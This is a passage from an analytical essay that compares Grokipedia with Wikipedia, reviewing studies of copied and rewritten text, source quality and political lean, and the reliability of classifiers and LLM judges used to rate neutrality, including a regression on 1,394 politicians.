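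Embeddings detect new content better than new framing, which is the choice of words, emphasis and order that favours one reading of the same facts. "Police shot a man" and "a man died in a shooting involving police" would get a high similarity score, though many readers would find the second more favourable to the police. Triedman and Mantzarlis warn about this in their study. An article can therefore score high and still be slanted. It can also score low only because Grok added a long section on the subject's childhood.

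### Nearly every article, days after the launch

Triedman collected 99.8% of Grokipedia between 28 and 30 October 2025, as Mantzarlis wrote in Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites*. Their paper compares 883,858 articles in chunks with Wikipedia's versions.

The Grokipedia articles with Wikipedia's Creative Commons notice had an average similarity of 0.90 to their Wikipedia counterparts, and those without it 0.77. The notice is a useful but imperfect sign of copying. A passage about the Mejia power station in West Bengal is identical in both encyclopedias, yet Grokipedia's article has no notice. The article on the actress Ellen David has one, although Grok rewrote the passage about her career.

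Political subjects changed more than most. Articles on members of the US Congress and the UK Parliament averaged below 0.8. Triedman and Mantzarlis mention some variation between parties for British politicians and none for American ones. The 2,056 articles they examined from Wikipedia's list of controversial topics averaged 0.73, compared with 0.82 for other articles. Of these controversial articles, 93.1% lacked the notice, a much higher share than in the whole encyclopedia.

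Two things could produce this gap. Controversial articles may be rewritten more often, or more heavily when they are. A rough calculation can separate these. If rewriting were equally heavy on every subject, the controversial articles would average

0.931 × 0.77 + 0.069 × 0.90 = 0.78.

That is 0.04 below the 0.82 for other articles, and the actual average of 0.73 is another 0.05 lower. So a little under half of the 0.09 gap comes from copying fewer controversial articles, and the rest from changing them more.

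Some of the changes clearly have a political direction. Grokipedia's article on media bias in the United States defines its subject as a "left-liberal slant" in major outlets, while Wikipedia's starts with the partisan newspapers of the 18th century. Wikipedia's article on masculism, a movement for men's rights, cites many scholars who consider it anti-feminist or misogynist, while Grokipedia's defends the movement's core claims as based on verifiable statistics. But the same sample of heavily changed articles also included one on comparative studies of the Roman and Han empires. Triedman and Mantzarlis call the sample far too small to support a conclusion about ideology.

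They rated sources in two ways, using Wikipedia's public list of disputed sources and quality scores for news sites that Hause Lin and other researchers compiled in 2023. Neither covers most of the citations in either encyclopedia.

According to Indicator, poorly rated sources make up 6.0% of Grokipedia's citations, twice their share in Wikipedia. Because Grokipedia also has almost twice as many citations in total, it has nearly four times as many citations of such sources. The share is a better guide than the count to how Grok chooses sources, and most of Grokipedia's citations are not to poorly rated sources.

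The rates are higher on controversial topics, where 85.5% of Grokipedia's articles cite at least one source that Wikipedia's editors consider "generally unreliable", and 21.7% cite at least one that they have blacklisted. By Lin's scores, 6.4% cite a source in the lowest group, compared with 1.9% of Wikipedia's articles.

The share of articles that cite at least one unreliable site depends on how many citations each article has. Suppose two encyclopedias each take 1% of their citations from unreliable sites. An article with 50 citations has a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of citing at least one such site, while an article with 150 has a 78% chance. This could badly distort a comparison of ordinary articles. It probably matters less for controversial ones, because Wikipedia's versions of heavily edited articles tend to have more citations than Grokipedia's.

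Grokipedia cites some alarming sources, including the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront and the conspiracy site InfoWars. Its article on the "Clinton body count", a conspiracy theory about deaths linked to Bill and Hillary Clinton, cites InfoWars twice without any warning about its reliability. But many of the sites that Grokipedia cites and Wikipedia almost never does have little to do with the American right. Grokipedia cites Ancient Origins, a site accused of promoting pseudoscience, 7,665 times, China's state-run *Global Times* 2,903 times, and Breitbart, a right-wing American site, 566 times. This looks more like weak quality control than a preference for conservative sources.

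Citations of Musk's own X account are another possible sign of the owner's influence. Grokipedia cites the account 186 times and Wikipedia 49 times, but Grokipedia's total is only about one citation for every 4,750 articles. Grokipedia also cites X in general about 40,000 more times than Wikipedia does, so the extra citations of Musk may reflect its heavier use of X overall.

### Source lean in the most-edited articles

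*Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) covers fewer articles but measures the political leaning of their sources. It starts with the 20,000 most-edited English Wikipedia articles, 17,790 of which had usable matches in Grokipedia. The preprint, *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025), dates the text collection to 5–11 November 2025, when Grokipedia version 0.1 was online. Heavily edited articles are often controversial, so the sample contains more disputed subjects than a random one would.

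Eight measures of similarity between the paired articles covered words, phrases, meaning and style. The measures mostly agreed, and principal components analysis, a standard statistical technique, combined them into one score that captured 94% of the variation. The scores formed two separate clusters. In about a third of the pairs, the Grokipedia article stayed close to the Wikipedia one, and in the rest it differed substantially.

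| Average per article | Similar pairs: Wikipedia | Similar pairs: Grokipedia | Different pairs: Wikipedia | Different pairs: Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 6,089 | 6,089 | 11,701 | 11,701 |
| Words | 5,062 | 5,125 | 6,915 | 8,983 |
| School grade needed to read the text | 10.2 | 10.0 | 10.9 | 16.9 |
| References per 1,000 words | 34 | 21 | 35 | 21 |

The rewritten articles are longer and much harder to read. The near-copies also have fewer references than the originals, but they are about the same length, so wordiness can't explain the difference. Grok seems to have kept Wikipedia's text while losing more than a third of its references.

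To estimate political lean, Mohammadi and Yasseri used a *source lean score*, which is a left-right rating of each news outlet averaged over an article's citations. If an article cites outlet j nⱼ times, and the outlet's rating is bⱼ, with higher numbers further right, the article's score is

L = Σ nⱼbⱼ / Σ nⱼ.

The shift for a matched pair is Grokipedia's score minus Wikipedia's, so a positive shift means Grokipedia's news sources are further right. The sums include only outlets with a rating. In the preprint, Yasseri and Mohammadi also excluded government and university websites, links to scholarly papers, and major platforms.

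In the similar pairs, the shift was close to zero, as expected when most of an article's sources come from Wikipedia. In the different pairs, the average shift was to the right, although many articles moved left. On the preprint's scale from −100% to +100%, the average source in the different pairs was 31% left in Wikipedia and 25% left in Grokipedia, so the rewritten articles' sources still leaned left overall but had moved about a fifth of the way to the centre. Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026), a statement from both researchers' university, describes the two encyclopedias' overall leanings as similar.

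In the published version, the rightward shift is strongest in religion, history, and literature and art. Politics is not among them, though it is one of the most heavily rewritten subjects. This fits poorly with the idea that xAI told Grok to use more conservative sources for political articles, but the categories are imprecise. The preprint calls the religion category "Religion and Ideologies", so it may include articles on political ideas, and a small language model sorted the articles by title alone.

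The ranking of subjects is less certain than the overall direction. Drafts of the preprint name politics, languages and business among the leading subjects, but only religion and history appear in every version. One likely reason is that the ratings changed. The preprint used scores from a dataset on news outlets' bias and factuality, whereas Mohammadi and Yasseri describe the published measure as based on outlets' audiences on social media. The data they released under the paper's title, *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* (2026), contain two ratings of political lean. A finding about a single subject should hold under both before anyone uses it in an argument about Musk.

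### Different kinds of sources

News outlets supply only some of an encyclopedia's citations. In *Epistemic Substitution*, Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert sorted every citation in 1,000 matched pairs of articles into eight kinds of source. They also chose heavily revised Wikipedia articles. The October 2026 version of their paper uses Grokipedia's text from September 2026.

Academic and journalistic sources make up 70.1% of Wikipedia's citations in this sample. News accounts for 43.5% of citations in Wikipedia and 30.9% in Grokipedia. The academic share falls much more sharply in relative terms, from about 27% to about 10%. Grokipedia relies more on several other kinds of source. Its share of material from advocacy groups and think tanks is 2.7 times Wikipedia's, and its share of user-generated content, such as blogs and social media posts, is 4.9 times Wikipedia's. User-generated content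 is still a small part of Grokipedia's citations, at only about 10% even in articles on culture and biography.

A language model, Gemini Flash 3.6, sorted the citations. Its labels matched a second model's on 81.8% of citations in a test sample. When the two models' labels matched, human coders nearly always confirmed them. When the labels differed, the humans agreed with each other only 30% of the time. Much of the difficulty was in telling news from opinion, so small differences in those categories deserve little weight. The drop in academic sources is too large to be explained by labeling errors of this kind.

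The academic share is lower in every broad subject. It falls from 35% to 25% in science and technology, and from 36% to 14% in history and society. McGrady suggests that Grok may rely on what it can find on the open web. Many scholarly books and journals are behind paywalls or only in print, so a volunteer with a library card can cite them when a search tool can't. This explanation is simpler than a political motive, which might explain the drop in history and society but probably not why articles on tropical storms cite fewer academic papers.

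Replacing left-leaning outlets with unrated sources could also shift the source lean score to the right. Suppose outlets are rated from −1 to +1, and a Wikipedia article cites a newspaper rated −0.5 six times and one rated 0 four times. Its score, the average over rated citations, is −0.30. Grok could move the score to −0.17 by adding two citations of an outlet rated +0.5. It could reach the same score without citing any right-leaning outlet, by replacing four of the citations of the left-leaning newspaper with government web pages, which have no rating.

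The near-copies provide a partial check on this. They lost over a third of their references but their average lean barely changed, so losing references indiscriminately doesn't seem to cause a shift. Replacing them selectively might cause one, which could be tested by counting how many left-leaning citations each article lost and how many right-leaning ones it gained.

Mehdizadeh and colleagues also followed 69 articles from November 2025 to September 2026. The typical article's length hardly changed, so the large cuts that Vlahos and colleagues found in politicians' biographies were not universal. The share of news sources fell by another 3.6 percentage points, while the share of reference works rose by 2.5. By September, Grokipedia was also citing itself, 269 times across 29 of the 1,000 articles, so a claim that Grok got wrong in one article can now serve as a source for another.

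### Why one study finds more sources and others find fewer

Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia has almost twice as many citations as Wikipedia, while Mohammadi and Yasseri found that it has far fewer per 1,000 words. These results differ partly because the first is a total and the second is a rate. For example, a Wikipedia article with 400 words and 12 references has 30 references per 1,000 words. If Grok expands it to 4,000 words and 84 references, it has seven times as many references but only 21 per 1,000 words, a 30% lower rate.

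Article length alone can't explain the conflicting results, because in heavily edited articles Grokipedia has fewer citations in total as well. Mehdizadeh and colleagues counted an average of 257.5 per article, compared with 336.7 in Wikipedia, even though Grokipedia's articles were about 1,600 words longer. The choice of articles matters most. Triedman and Mantzarlis included hundreds of thousands of obscure subjects on which Wikipedia's volunteers have written a few paragraphs, and Grok can easily add dozens of sources to those. Volunteers have been adding references on the most-edited subjects for years, and Grok cites fewer sources there than they do.

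The number of citations in Grok's articles also tracks their length very closely. Grok adds about 21 citations for every additional 1,000 words on almost any subject, a pattern Mehdizadeh and colleagues compare to a mechanical quota. Wikipedia's rate varies much more from article to article.

The studies also define a citation differently. Triedman and Mantzarlis rated sources by web domain, which doesn't work for a printed book without a link. Mehdizadeh and colleagues included such books, and when a Wikipedia footnote named several sources, they counted each one. That should raise Wikipedia's count, but their rates of 34.0 citations per 1,000 words for Wikipedia and 21.8 for Grokipedia were almost the same as Mohammadi and Yasseri's 35 and 20. Counting rules therefore probably explain little of the conflict.

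Having more references also doesn't make an article better supported. That depends on whether each source backs up the sentence it follows, which none of these studies checked on a large scale.

### City articles in versions 0.1 and 0.2

Batzdorfer and Tölkes (2026), in *Directional Semantic Drift Across Grokipedia Versions*, compared 1,387 Grokipedia articles on cities, 986 American and 401 German, with their Wikipedia versions. One would expect these articles to be less political than articles on politicians. They collected the articles from both encyclopedias on 30 October 2025 and again on 8 December, after Grokipedia moved to version 0.2. For each Grokipedia article, they averaged its sentence embeddings and measured its distance from the Wikipedia version, where zero means identical.

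On average, Grokipedia moved closer to Wikipedia, with the distance falling by 0.184 after adjusting for article length, population, country and political content. But the 174 Grokipedia articles that carried the Wikipedia notice in October had all lost it by December, and they ended up further from Wikipedia than the articles that had never had it. Grok had apparently replaced copies with new text. An average over all cities would not show this, since most articles moved closer to Wikipedia.

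Batzdorfer and Tölkes also had a language model estimate how much each article dealt with refugees, asylum or shelters. As Grokipedia's coverage of these subjects increased, its distance from Wikipedia tended to increase too. The effect was more than three times that of an equal increase in Wikipedia's coverage. This suggests that the texts diverged partly through new material on migration, but the measure doesn't show whether that material favoured stricter or looser policies.

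The results should be read with some caution. Batzdorfer and Tölkes also placed the articles on a simplified map of meaning, on which Wikipedia's articles moved about as far in six weeks as Grokipedia's did (0.152 and 0.153). Wikipedia had no new version, and its city articles don't normally change much in six weeks, so some of the measured movement may come from the method. Grokipedia's update also combined a new model with changes to how Grok found sources, and Batzdorfer and Tölkes say they can't separate the effects of these from those of a change in xAI's prompts.

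### Ratings of outlets and ratings of passages

A source lean score treats every citation of an outlet alike. A conservative columnist in the *New York Times* gets the newspaper's rating, and so does a news report that an article cites only to dispute it. Mehdizadeh and colleagues found 584 citations that led to the opinion sections of six major news sites, and an outlet rating would have treated all of them as ordinary reporting.

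An article can also lean without citing any outlet that has a rating. Grokipedia's article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, mentions a food contamination scandal in its introduction and cites a public conversation with the Grok chatbot. The user began that conversation by asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. A source lean score would ignore this citation, although it is better evidence of how the sentence got there than any newspaper rating. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 links to public Grok conversations.

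A further problem with audience-based ratings is that they show who shares an outlet's articles, which may differ from how the outlet reports. Using a similar measure, Faris and colleagues rated Wikipedia itself as centre-right in 2016. If conservatives often share a religious news site, the site will get a right-leaning score, and an article on church history that cites it for the date of a church council will score further to the right.

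These errors matter less for an average over thousands of pairs than for one article, provided that they affect both encyclopedias equally, which they may not. If Wikipedia's editors cite partisan outlets mostly as evidence of what partisans believe, while Grok cites them for facts, the two encyclopedias could get the same score despite using these sources very differently. Rating sources also can't detect slant in the uncited passages that PolitiFact found. Studies that rate the wording itself are better suited to that.

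### Wikipedia's source list as a yardstick

Using Wikipedia's list of unreliable sources to compare the two encyclopedias is partly circular, because Wikipedia's editors both write the list and remove those sources from Wikipedia. Wikipedia will therefore look good on this measure even if its editors chose the list badly. Ratios can also make a small difference look large when both rates are low. If 0.1% of Wikipedia's articles cite a blacklisted site and 1% of Grokipedia's do, Grokipedia's rate is ten times as high, but 99% of its articles still cite none.

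Lin's scores are a better measure because Wikipedia's editors didn't make them. They show a difference in quality in the same direction, which is hard to dismiss as a product of Wikipedia's rules. Supporters of Grokipedia could reply that professional raters and Wikipedia's editors share the same assumptions about which institutions to trust, and neither list can rule that out. Checking a random sample of claims from low-rated sources against primary documents would be slower but more convincing.

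Even a perfect measure of source quality would not measure slant, because poor sources can be left-wing, right-wing, foreign or just inaccurate about a subject such as archaeology. Low-rated sources would show slant only if they favoured one side. Showing that xAI steered the encyclopedia would also require a reason to think it wanted those sources in particular.

### Why political articles changed the most

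If Musk wanted to correct Wikipedia's politics, we would expect xAI to rewrite political articles more heavily, since his complaints were about political subjects and xAI had little reason to change articles on power stations. Readers' suggestions can't explain the heavier rewriting at launch, because Triedman collected the text within three days of the site opening.

But other explanations predict the same pattern. In *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, Hadad and colleagues used the Creative Commons notice to identify which articles Grok had rewritten, then looked for features of the Wikipedia versions that predicted rewriting. The strongest predictor was the number of references. Recent edits and reverts also predicted rewriting. Political articles tend to have many references, recent edits and reverts, so Grok may have rewritten them because they had plenty of sources to work with, or because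 their text was changing quickly.

Triedman and Mantzarlis's results fit this. In a random sample of 30,000 articles, those Wikipedia rated highest for quality were far more likely to lack the notice. So were articles on business, military history, religion and philosophy, while those on science, sports and technology were more often copies. If xAI had a limited budget for rewriting, it might well have started with the subjects with the most material.

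City articles are even harder to explain by politics, because Musk has no well-known dispute with Wikipedia over its descriptions of medium-sized German towns. Only 174 of the 1,387 city articles in Batzdorfer and Tölkes's sample had the notice in October. The 87% that lacked it is close to the 93% for controversial topics and well above the rate for Grokipedia as a whole. Mohammadi and Yasseri also list geography among the subjects where the two encyclopedias differ most.

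Audience demand doesn't explain the rewriting especially well either. Popular articles were more likely to appear in Grokipedia, but Hadad and colleagues found that Grok was less likely to rewrite them when the other features were held constant. A company adapting its text to please readers would presumably start with the pages they visit most.

In their preprint, Yasseri and Mohammadi suggested that a rightward shift concentrated in contested subjects might reflect a systematic decision by Grokipedia's creators, but acknowledged that nobody could check this without the prompts. The published paper omits the suggestion. The omission seems right, because the available sources also differ by subject. Wikipedia's history articles rely heavily on scholarly books, and a model that can't read them has to use other sources.

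Researchers could learn more by adding subject matter to the statistical model that Hadad and colleagues used. If political articles were still rewritten more often than nonpolitical ones with the same numbers of references, edits and reverts, the amount of available material would no longer be a good explanation. The test with other companies' models described earlier would also help if researchers gave those models the same search tool and checked whether their sources shifted right in the same subjects.

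## Rating articles with classifiers and language models

Researchers have to rate an article's text instead of its sources to find a loaded adjective or a missing objection. They usually use software to do this. Some use a classifier, a model trained on texts with known labels. Others use an LLM judge, a large language model that follows written instructions for rating a text. Both methods give each article a numerical score, and both can make errors that look like slant.

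### A classifier trained on newspapers

In *Multilingual Coarse Political Stance Classification of Media*, España-Bonet (2023) trained a model to separate left-leaning from right-leaning news. España-Bonet labelled each article with its newspaper's overall rating from sites such as AllSides, and kept only articles on subjects likely to show a lean, such as government and immigration. The English version was trained on about 360,000 articles and outputs a number from 0 (left) to 1 (right).

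The English version of the classifier was right 98% of the time on articles from the newspapers it had trained on. It labelled 82% of *Slate*'s articles left and 89% of *The National Pulse*'s right, though it had never seen either outlet. These outlets are far apart politically, so the test was fairly easy. The classifier also has no neutral category, and España-Bonet designed it to place whole outlets, not single articles.

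In *Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?*, Eibl, Coppolillo and colleagues (2026) applied this classifier to 12 articles, one from each encyclopedia on each of six subjects that divide Americans in opinion polls: abortion, cannabis legalization, climate change, gender identity, gun control and immigration. They downloaded the articles in November and December 2025, scored every sentence, and averaged the scores for each article.

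Most of the averages in both encyclopedias were left of the midpoint. Grokipedia was further right on all six subjects, and the difference was statistically significant on four. Its articles on cannabis and gun control averaged about 0.6, slightly right of the midpoint. All six differences would go in the same direction by chance only about 3% of the time, so this is some evidence of a relative lean on subjects like these, even with so few articles.

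Eibl and colleagues also looked at the first 18% of each article, since many readers get no further. The two encyclopedias gave left-leaning sentences similar prominence, but Grokipedia tended to place right-leaning ones higher on the page. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference in prominence was 0.28 for right-leaning sentences and 0.07 for left-leaning ones. One of the six subjects, with a difference of 0.73, raised the right-leaning average considerably, and the other five averaged 0.19.

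The finding that both encyclopedias lean left is much weaker, because it depends on what the classifier does with neutral sentences. Suppose it gives plain factual sentences an average of 0.3, perhaps because left-leaning newspapers print more of them. An article with 80% factual sentences and 20% perfectly balanced political ones would score

0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.34,

which looks left-leaning. If another article had only 60% factual sentences, it would score 0.38 and appear to be further right, although neither article favours anyone.

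The examples that Eibl and colleagues print suggest that their classifier confuses describing a position with supporting it. It labeled as "left" a Grokipedia sentence reporting that the Sandy Hook school shooting killed 20 children and six adults and renewed calls for federal action. It labeled as "right" a Wikipedia sentence reporting the philosopher Michael Huemer's argument that gun control may be wrong even if it works, although Wikipedia attributes the argument to him, as its neutrality rule requires. Koch and Posztos acknowledge that the sentence classifier they used on American politicians has the same problem.

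On four subjects, Grokipedia's sentences tended to split into left-leaning and right-leaning groups more than Wikipedia's did. An article that argued for the right in some passages and copied Wikipedia in others would show this pattern, but so would one that fairly summarised both sides' arguments.

### How an LLM judge works, and how it fails

An LLM judge doesn't need labelled training articles. Researchers give it instructions and the article's text, ask it to choose from a fixed set of labels, and convert its choice into a number. The judge can consider a long article as a whole, and in principle it can tell a quotation from an endorsement, but researchers have to test whether it does so reliably.

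*Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on labelling 12,000 news articles as left, centre or right. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the existing labels 48% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Grok 4 matched them 43% of the time and DeepSeek V3.2 37%. The commercial models labelled far too many articles as centre.

Dutta and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between GPT-4o and human raters of television news, which seems to conflict with this. But they asked for a score from 0 to 100, and a judge can put texts in roughly the right order while placing too many of them near the middle. Order matters more than exact labels when comparing two encyclopedias, but a judge with this bias will probably make the gap between the two look too small.

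Models may also apply a different standard of neutrality from Wikipedia's editors. *Seeing Like an AI* (2024) tested whether models could detect breaches of Wikipedia's neutrality rule. With the best prompt, accuracy was 64%, compared with 50% for chance. When the models rewrote biased passages, they removed most of the words that the editors had removed but also changed a lot that the editors had left alone. Today's models are much more capable, but they still may not apply the rule as an experienced editor would.

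A judge may also be lenient toward its own writing. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this on tasks where a program can check the answers. They counted how often a judge passed work that had actually failed, and compared the rate for the judge's own work with the rate for work by unrelated models:

self-preference = (failures passed in own work) / (failures passed in others' work).

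The numerator and denominator are both rates, so a judge that is equally lenient toward everyone scores 1. Most judges scored above 1 on at least one task. The preference was much stronger when a judge compared two answers side by side than when it scored them separately. A majority vote by judges from five companies reduced the preference but did not eliminate it.

Some of this apparent favouritism is general error in judging answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) examined questions on which a judge's own answer was wrong or worse than a rival's. It compared how likely the judge was to vote for that answer with how likely it was to vote for another model's equally poor one. The two probabilities were often close, presumably because the questions were hard for the judges. With this correction, about half of the earlier findings of self-preference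 lost statistical significance. The remaining bias is smaller than it first appeared, but it is still a reason not to use Grok as the only judge of Grokipedia.

### Audits of the introductions

Larry Sanger published one of the first tests with an LLM judge, which rated Grokipedia as more neutral than Wikipedia. On 28 October 2025, the day after Grokipedia launched, Sanger had ChatGPT 4o rate the introductions of articles on 11 controversial topics from 1 (entirely neutral) to 5 (one-sided). Wikipedia averaged 3.5 and Grokipedia 2.1. Grokipedia scored better on eight topics and the same on three.

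He also graded Grokipedia's article about himself and gave it a "C". The article was repetitive, contained invented claims and implied that his father's work on seabirds had made him an agnostic. Still, he thought a "C" was a considerable achievement for a first version, and that using a wider range of sources had produced richer detail.

Sanger says his ratings are not a scientific study. He had chosen the topics to illustrate Wikipedia's bias, so almost any other encyclopedia would probably have looked better on them. The articles he paired also don't always cover the same subject. For Gaza, he compared Wikipedia's article on the war with Grokipedia's on the wider Gaza–Israel conflict.

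Sanger's definition of neutrality matters even more. He prompted ChatGPT to treat an article as biased if it takes a definite side on any question that the public widely or prominently debates. Wikipedia's introduction to alternative medicine, which calls it pseudoscience, got a 5, the worst possible score. The same introduction could be neutral under Wikipedia's own rule, which gives views space according to their standing in reliable sources. So Sanger's test partly measures how often an encyclopedia sides with experts against a section of the public. The test also measures the size of a bias but not its direction. Both articles on Gamergate, a 2014 controversy over video games and harassment, got a 4, though they leaned in opposite directions.

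In *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, Hadad and colleagues covered more pages, using Grokipedia version 0.1. They found that page views best predicted which Wikipedia articles were included in Grokipedia. With other features held constant, the estimated chance of inclusion rose from 0.5% for the least-viewed group to 83% for the most-viewed.

They then compared 185 pairs of pages on American politics, 150 on geopolitics and 60 on conspiracy theories. To study how each encyclopedia tells its stories, they used software that reduces sentences to who did what to whom. A sentence in which Senator Mark Kelly credits Donald Trump with a peace deal becomes a supportive link from Kelly to Trump. For people and organizations with many such links, they calculated

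balance = (supportive − hostile) / (supportive + hostile).

Someone with 30 supportive links and 10 hostile ones has a balance of 0.5. More than three-quarters of the people and organizations had nearly the same balance in both encyclopedias. Marco Rubio and the commentator Candace Owens were among the exceptions. This suggests that Grok mostly kept Wikipedia's account of who opposed whom. However, reducing sentences to links discards most of the adjectives and emphasis that make up framing.

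Hadad and colleagues compared the wording by using a small model, gemma3:4b, to pick out the sentences in each introduction that praised someone or something and those that focused on a dispute. The correlation between the two encyclopedias' shares of praising sentences was 0.47 in American politics, 0.65 in geopolitics and 0.54 on conspiracy pages. For sentences about disputes, the correlations were 0.41, 0.65 and 0.47.

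A high correlation doesn't rule out slant, because the correlation would be perfect even if Grokipedia raised every page's share of praise by the same amount. The exceptions are more informative. Grokipedia's introductions to Trump, Rubio, Marjorie Taylor Greene and Pete Hegseth had more praise and less about disputes than Wikipedia's. All four are Republicans, but a few striking examples don't show how the parties compare on average. Hadad and colleagues chose gemma3:4b after looking over its output, which is a limited check on its accuracy. However, other models gave moderately to highly correlated scores.

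### Four judges and 1,394 politicians

Vlahos and colleagues used a larger sample and full articles. They started with people who had served in national governments between 2016 and 2023 and assigned each person their party's scores from V-Party, a dataset in which political scientists rate parties. One of the nine scores measures support for a smaller government role in the economy, and others cover LGBT equality, immigration, women's equality at work, populism and commitment to democracy.

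The final sample covers 145 countries and includes only 75 Americans. The text dates from 26 March 2026, twelve days after Grokipedia's mass rewrite began.

The four judges were Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4, Mistral Medium 3.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each rated every article once, on its own and without citations. The prompt gave the politician's name and a definition of neutrality modelled on Wikipedia's rule, but not the name of the encyclopedia. The labels ran from "strongly biased against" (−2) through "fully neutral" (0) to "strongly biased in favor" (+2).

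| Judge | Wikipedia articles rated neutral | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia's average distance from neutral | Grokipedia's average distance from neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 34.7% | 15.2% | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Grok | 70.0% | 65.6% | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Mistral | 86.7% | 79.2% | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek | 89.7% | 84.2% | 0.13 | 0.20 |

All four judges rated Grokipedia as less neutral than Wikipedia. On average, they labeled 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7% of Wikipedia's non-neutral, but these percentages depend heavily on the choice of judges. Claude alone accounts for more than half of the difference between the two percentages.

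The ratings measure whether an article favours a person, not whether it is left or right. To find slant, Vlahos and colleagues tested whether the favour depends on the politics of the person's party. They subtracted Grokipedia's rating from Wikipedia's for each politician and judge, and fitted

Wikipedia − Grokipedia = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₉x₉ + error.

Each x is one of the party scores, rescaled so that 0 is the sample average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Each β is the change in the gap when that score rises by one standard deviation and the other eight stay the same. A negative gap means Grokipedia's article is more favorable to the politician than Wikipedia's.

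The estimate of α is −0.165, so Grokipedia is slightly kinder to a politician whose party is average on everything. The coefficient for the economic right is −0.226 and the one for LGBT equality is +0.172. Adding these up gives the expected gap for different kinds of politician, with the other seven scores at their averages:

| Economic position | Support for LGBT equality | Expected gap | Kinder encyclopedia |
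|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | −0.165 | Grokipedia |
| 1 SD to the right | Average | −0.391 | Grokipedia |
| 1 SD to the right | 1 SD below average | −0.563 | Grokipedia |
| 1 SD to the left | 1 SD above average | +0.233 | Wikipedia |

The third politician scores a little over half a step higher on the five-point scale in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia, while the fourth scores about a quarter of a step lower. These differences are moderate, but they clearly go in opposite directions. The "average" politician is also right of center, because 82% of the sample belong to parties on the right half of V-Party's economic scale. Grokipedia's more favorable coverage of politicians in general may therefore partly reflect more favorable coverage of the right.

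In separate regressions for the two encyclopedias, a politician one standard deviation further to the economic right is rated 0.221 higher in Grokipedia and 0.005 lower in Wikipedia. The Wikipedia difference is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so nearly all of the economic gap comes from Grokipedia. Support for LGBT equality lowers the rating by 0.095 in Grokipedia and raises it by 0.077 in Wikipedia, so the two contribute similar amounts to that gap. If the judges are right, Musk's complaint about Wikipedia has some basis on social issues, and Grokipedia has overcorrected.

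These regressions explain 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6% in Wikipedia's. Vlahos and colleagues attribute all of this explained variation to ideology, but the regressions also include which judge gave each rating. Calculations from their published averages suggest that differences between judges account for about 7 percentage points in Grokipedia and 4 in Wikipedia, leaving roughly 15% and 1.5% for ideology. Ideology therefore explains less of the variation in both encyclopedias than reported, but about ten times as much in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia, rather than nearly four times.

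### How far to trust the judges

The four judges all gave the same label to only 24% of articles. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.40. Much of the disagreement is about strictness, since Claude rated only a quarter of articles neutral and DeepSeek rated 87% neutral. All four labels were within one step of each other for 88% of articles, but this is a fairly weak test of agreement because three of the judges nearly always chose neutral or a label next to it.

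Subtracting one encyclopedia's rating from the other's mostly cancels any strictness the judges apply equally to both, but it might not cancel their political bias. Suppose Grokipedia flatters all politicians equally, and left-leaning judges detect flattery only when its subject is on the right. Grokipedia would then have a large coefficient for the economic right, and Wikipedia, which flatters less, would have almost none, much like the actual results.

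Vlahos and colleagues chose judges with different political tendencies to reduce this risk, but their regressions pool all four, so they don't show whether each judge alone would give the same coefficients. Publishing a separate regression for each judge would help. A more direct check would be to change only the politician's name and party in flattering passages and see whether the ratings change.

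The test without the neutrality definition, in which 86% of the labels stayed the same, is also weaker than it looks. The shorter prompt kept part of the definition, since it still described a "fully neutral" article as one with a neutral tone and balanced treatment of controversies. And because most labels are neutral, a judge could repeat many of them while making little use of the text. Running the original prompt twice would show how many labels change by chance, which would make the 86% easier to interpret.

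The most important gap is that nobody has compared these ratings with those of human readers, as Vlahos and colleagues acknowledge. Conservative and liberal readers could score a few hundred articles without knowing which encyclopedia each came from. If both groups found the same pattern, the judges' politics would be an unlikely explanation for it. If only the liberals did, the coefficients would reflect the judges' politics as much as Grokipedia's content.

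Until someone does this, I'd treat the direction of the result as fairly credible and its size as uncertain.

### What Grok's own ratings show

Grok rated Grokipedia slightly less neutral than Wikipedia, even though self-preference would push its ratings the other way. Its rating also makes the result harder to dismiss as the opinion of xAI's competitors.

Grok may still have been somewhat lenient. It rated Grokipedia's articles 11% further from neutral than Wikipedia's, compared with 34% for Claude, 48% for Mistral and 60% for DeepSeek. Self-preference would produce this pattern, but so would biases shared by the writer and the judge. A model that treats a phrase as neutral when writing will probably also rate it as neutral.

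Vlahos and colleagues conclude from Grok's ratings that the bias is in the text and not an artifact of the judges. That conclusion is too strong, because all four judges may have learned their standard of neutrality from Wikipedia. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among judges with independent standards.

Grok's ratings also don't show that xAI asked for slanted articles. A model may be better at checking a biography against a definition of neutrality than at writing a long one from search results. For example, Grok could repeat flattery from a politician's own website when writing an article, then detect it when rating the article. Instructions from xAI to favour certain views could also lead Grok to write articles that it later rates as slanted. Kennedy and colleagues found that Grok 4 was the best of the nine models they tested at writing slanted news summaries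 on request, in either direction. Such instructions would therefore probably work, but the finding doesn't show that xAI gave them.

Amplification alone doesn't explain the coefficients. If Grok only wrote about each politician in the voice of their own side, its articles should be more positive about everyone, without favouring the economic right. But the coefficients don't clearly show that Musk's views are the cause either. Immigration is one of his main political concerns, yet a party's position on it had no significant effect on Grokipedia's ratings once the other scores were held constant. Conservative sources or a general instruction to counter left-wing bias could also have produced the coefficients for economics and LGBT equality.

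### Why the audits disagree

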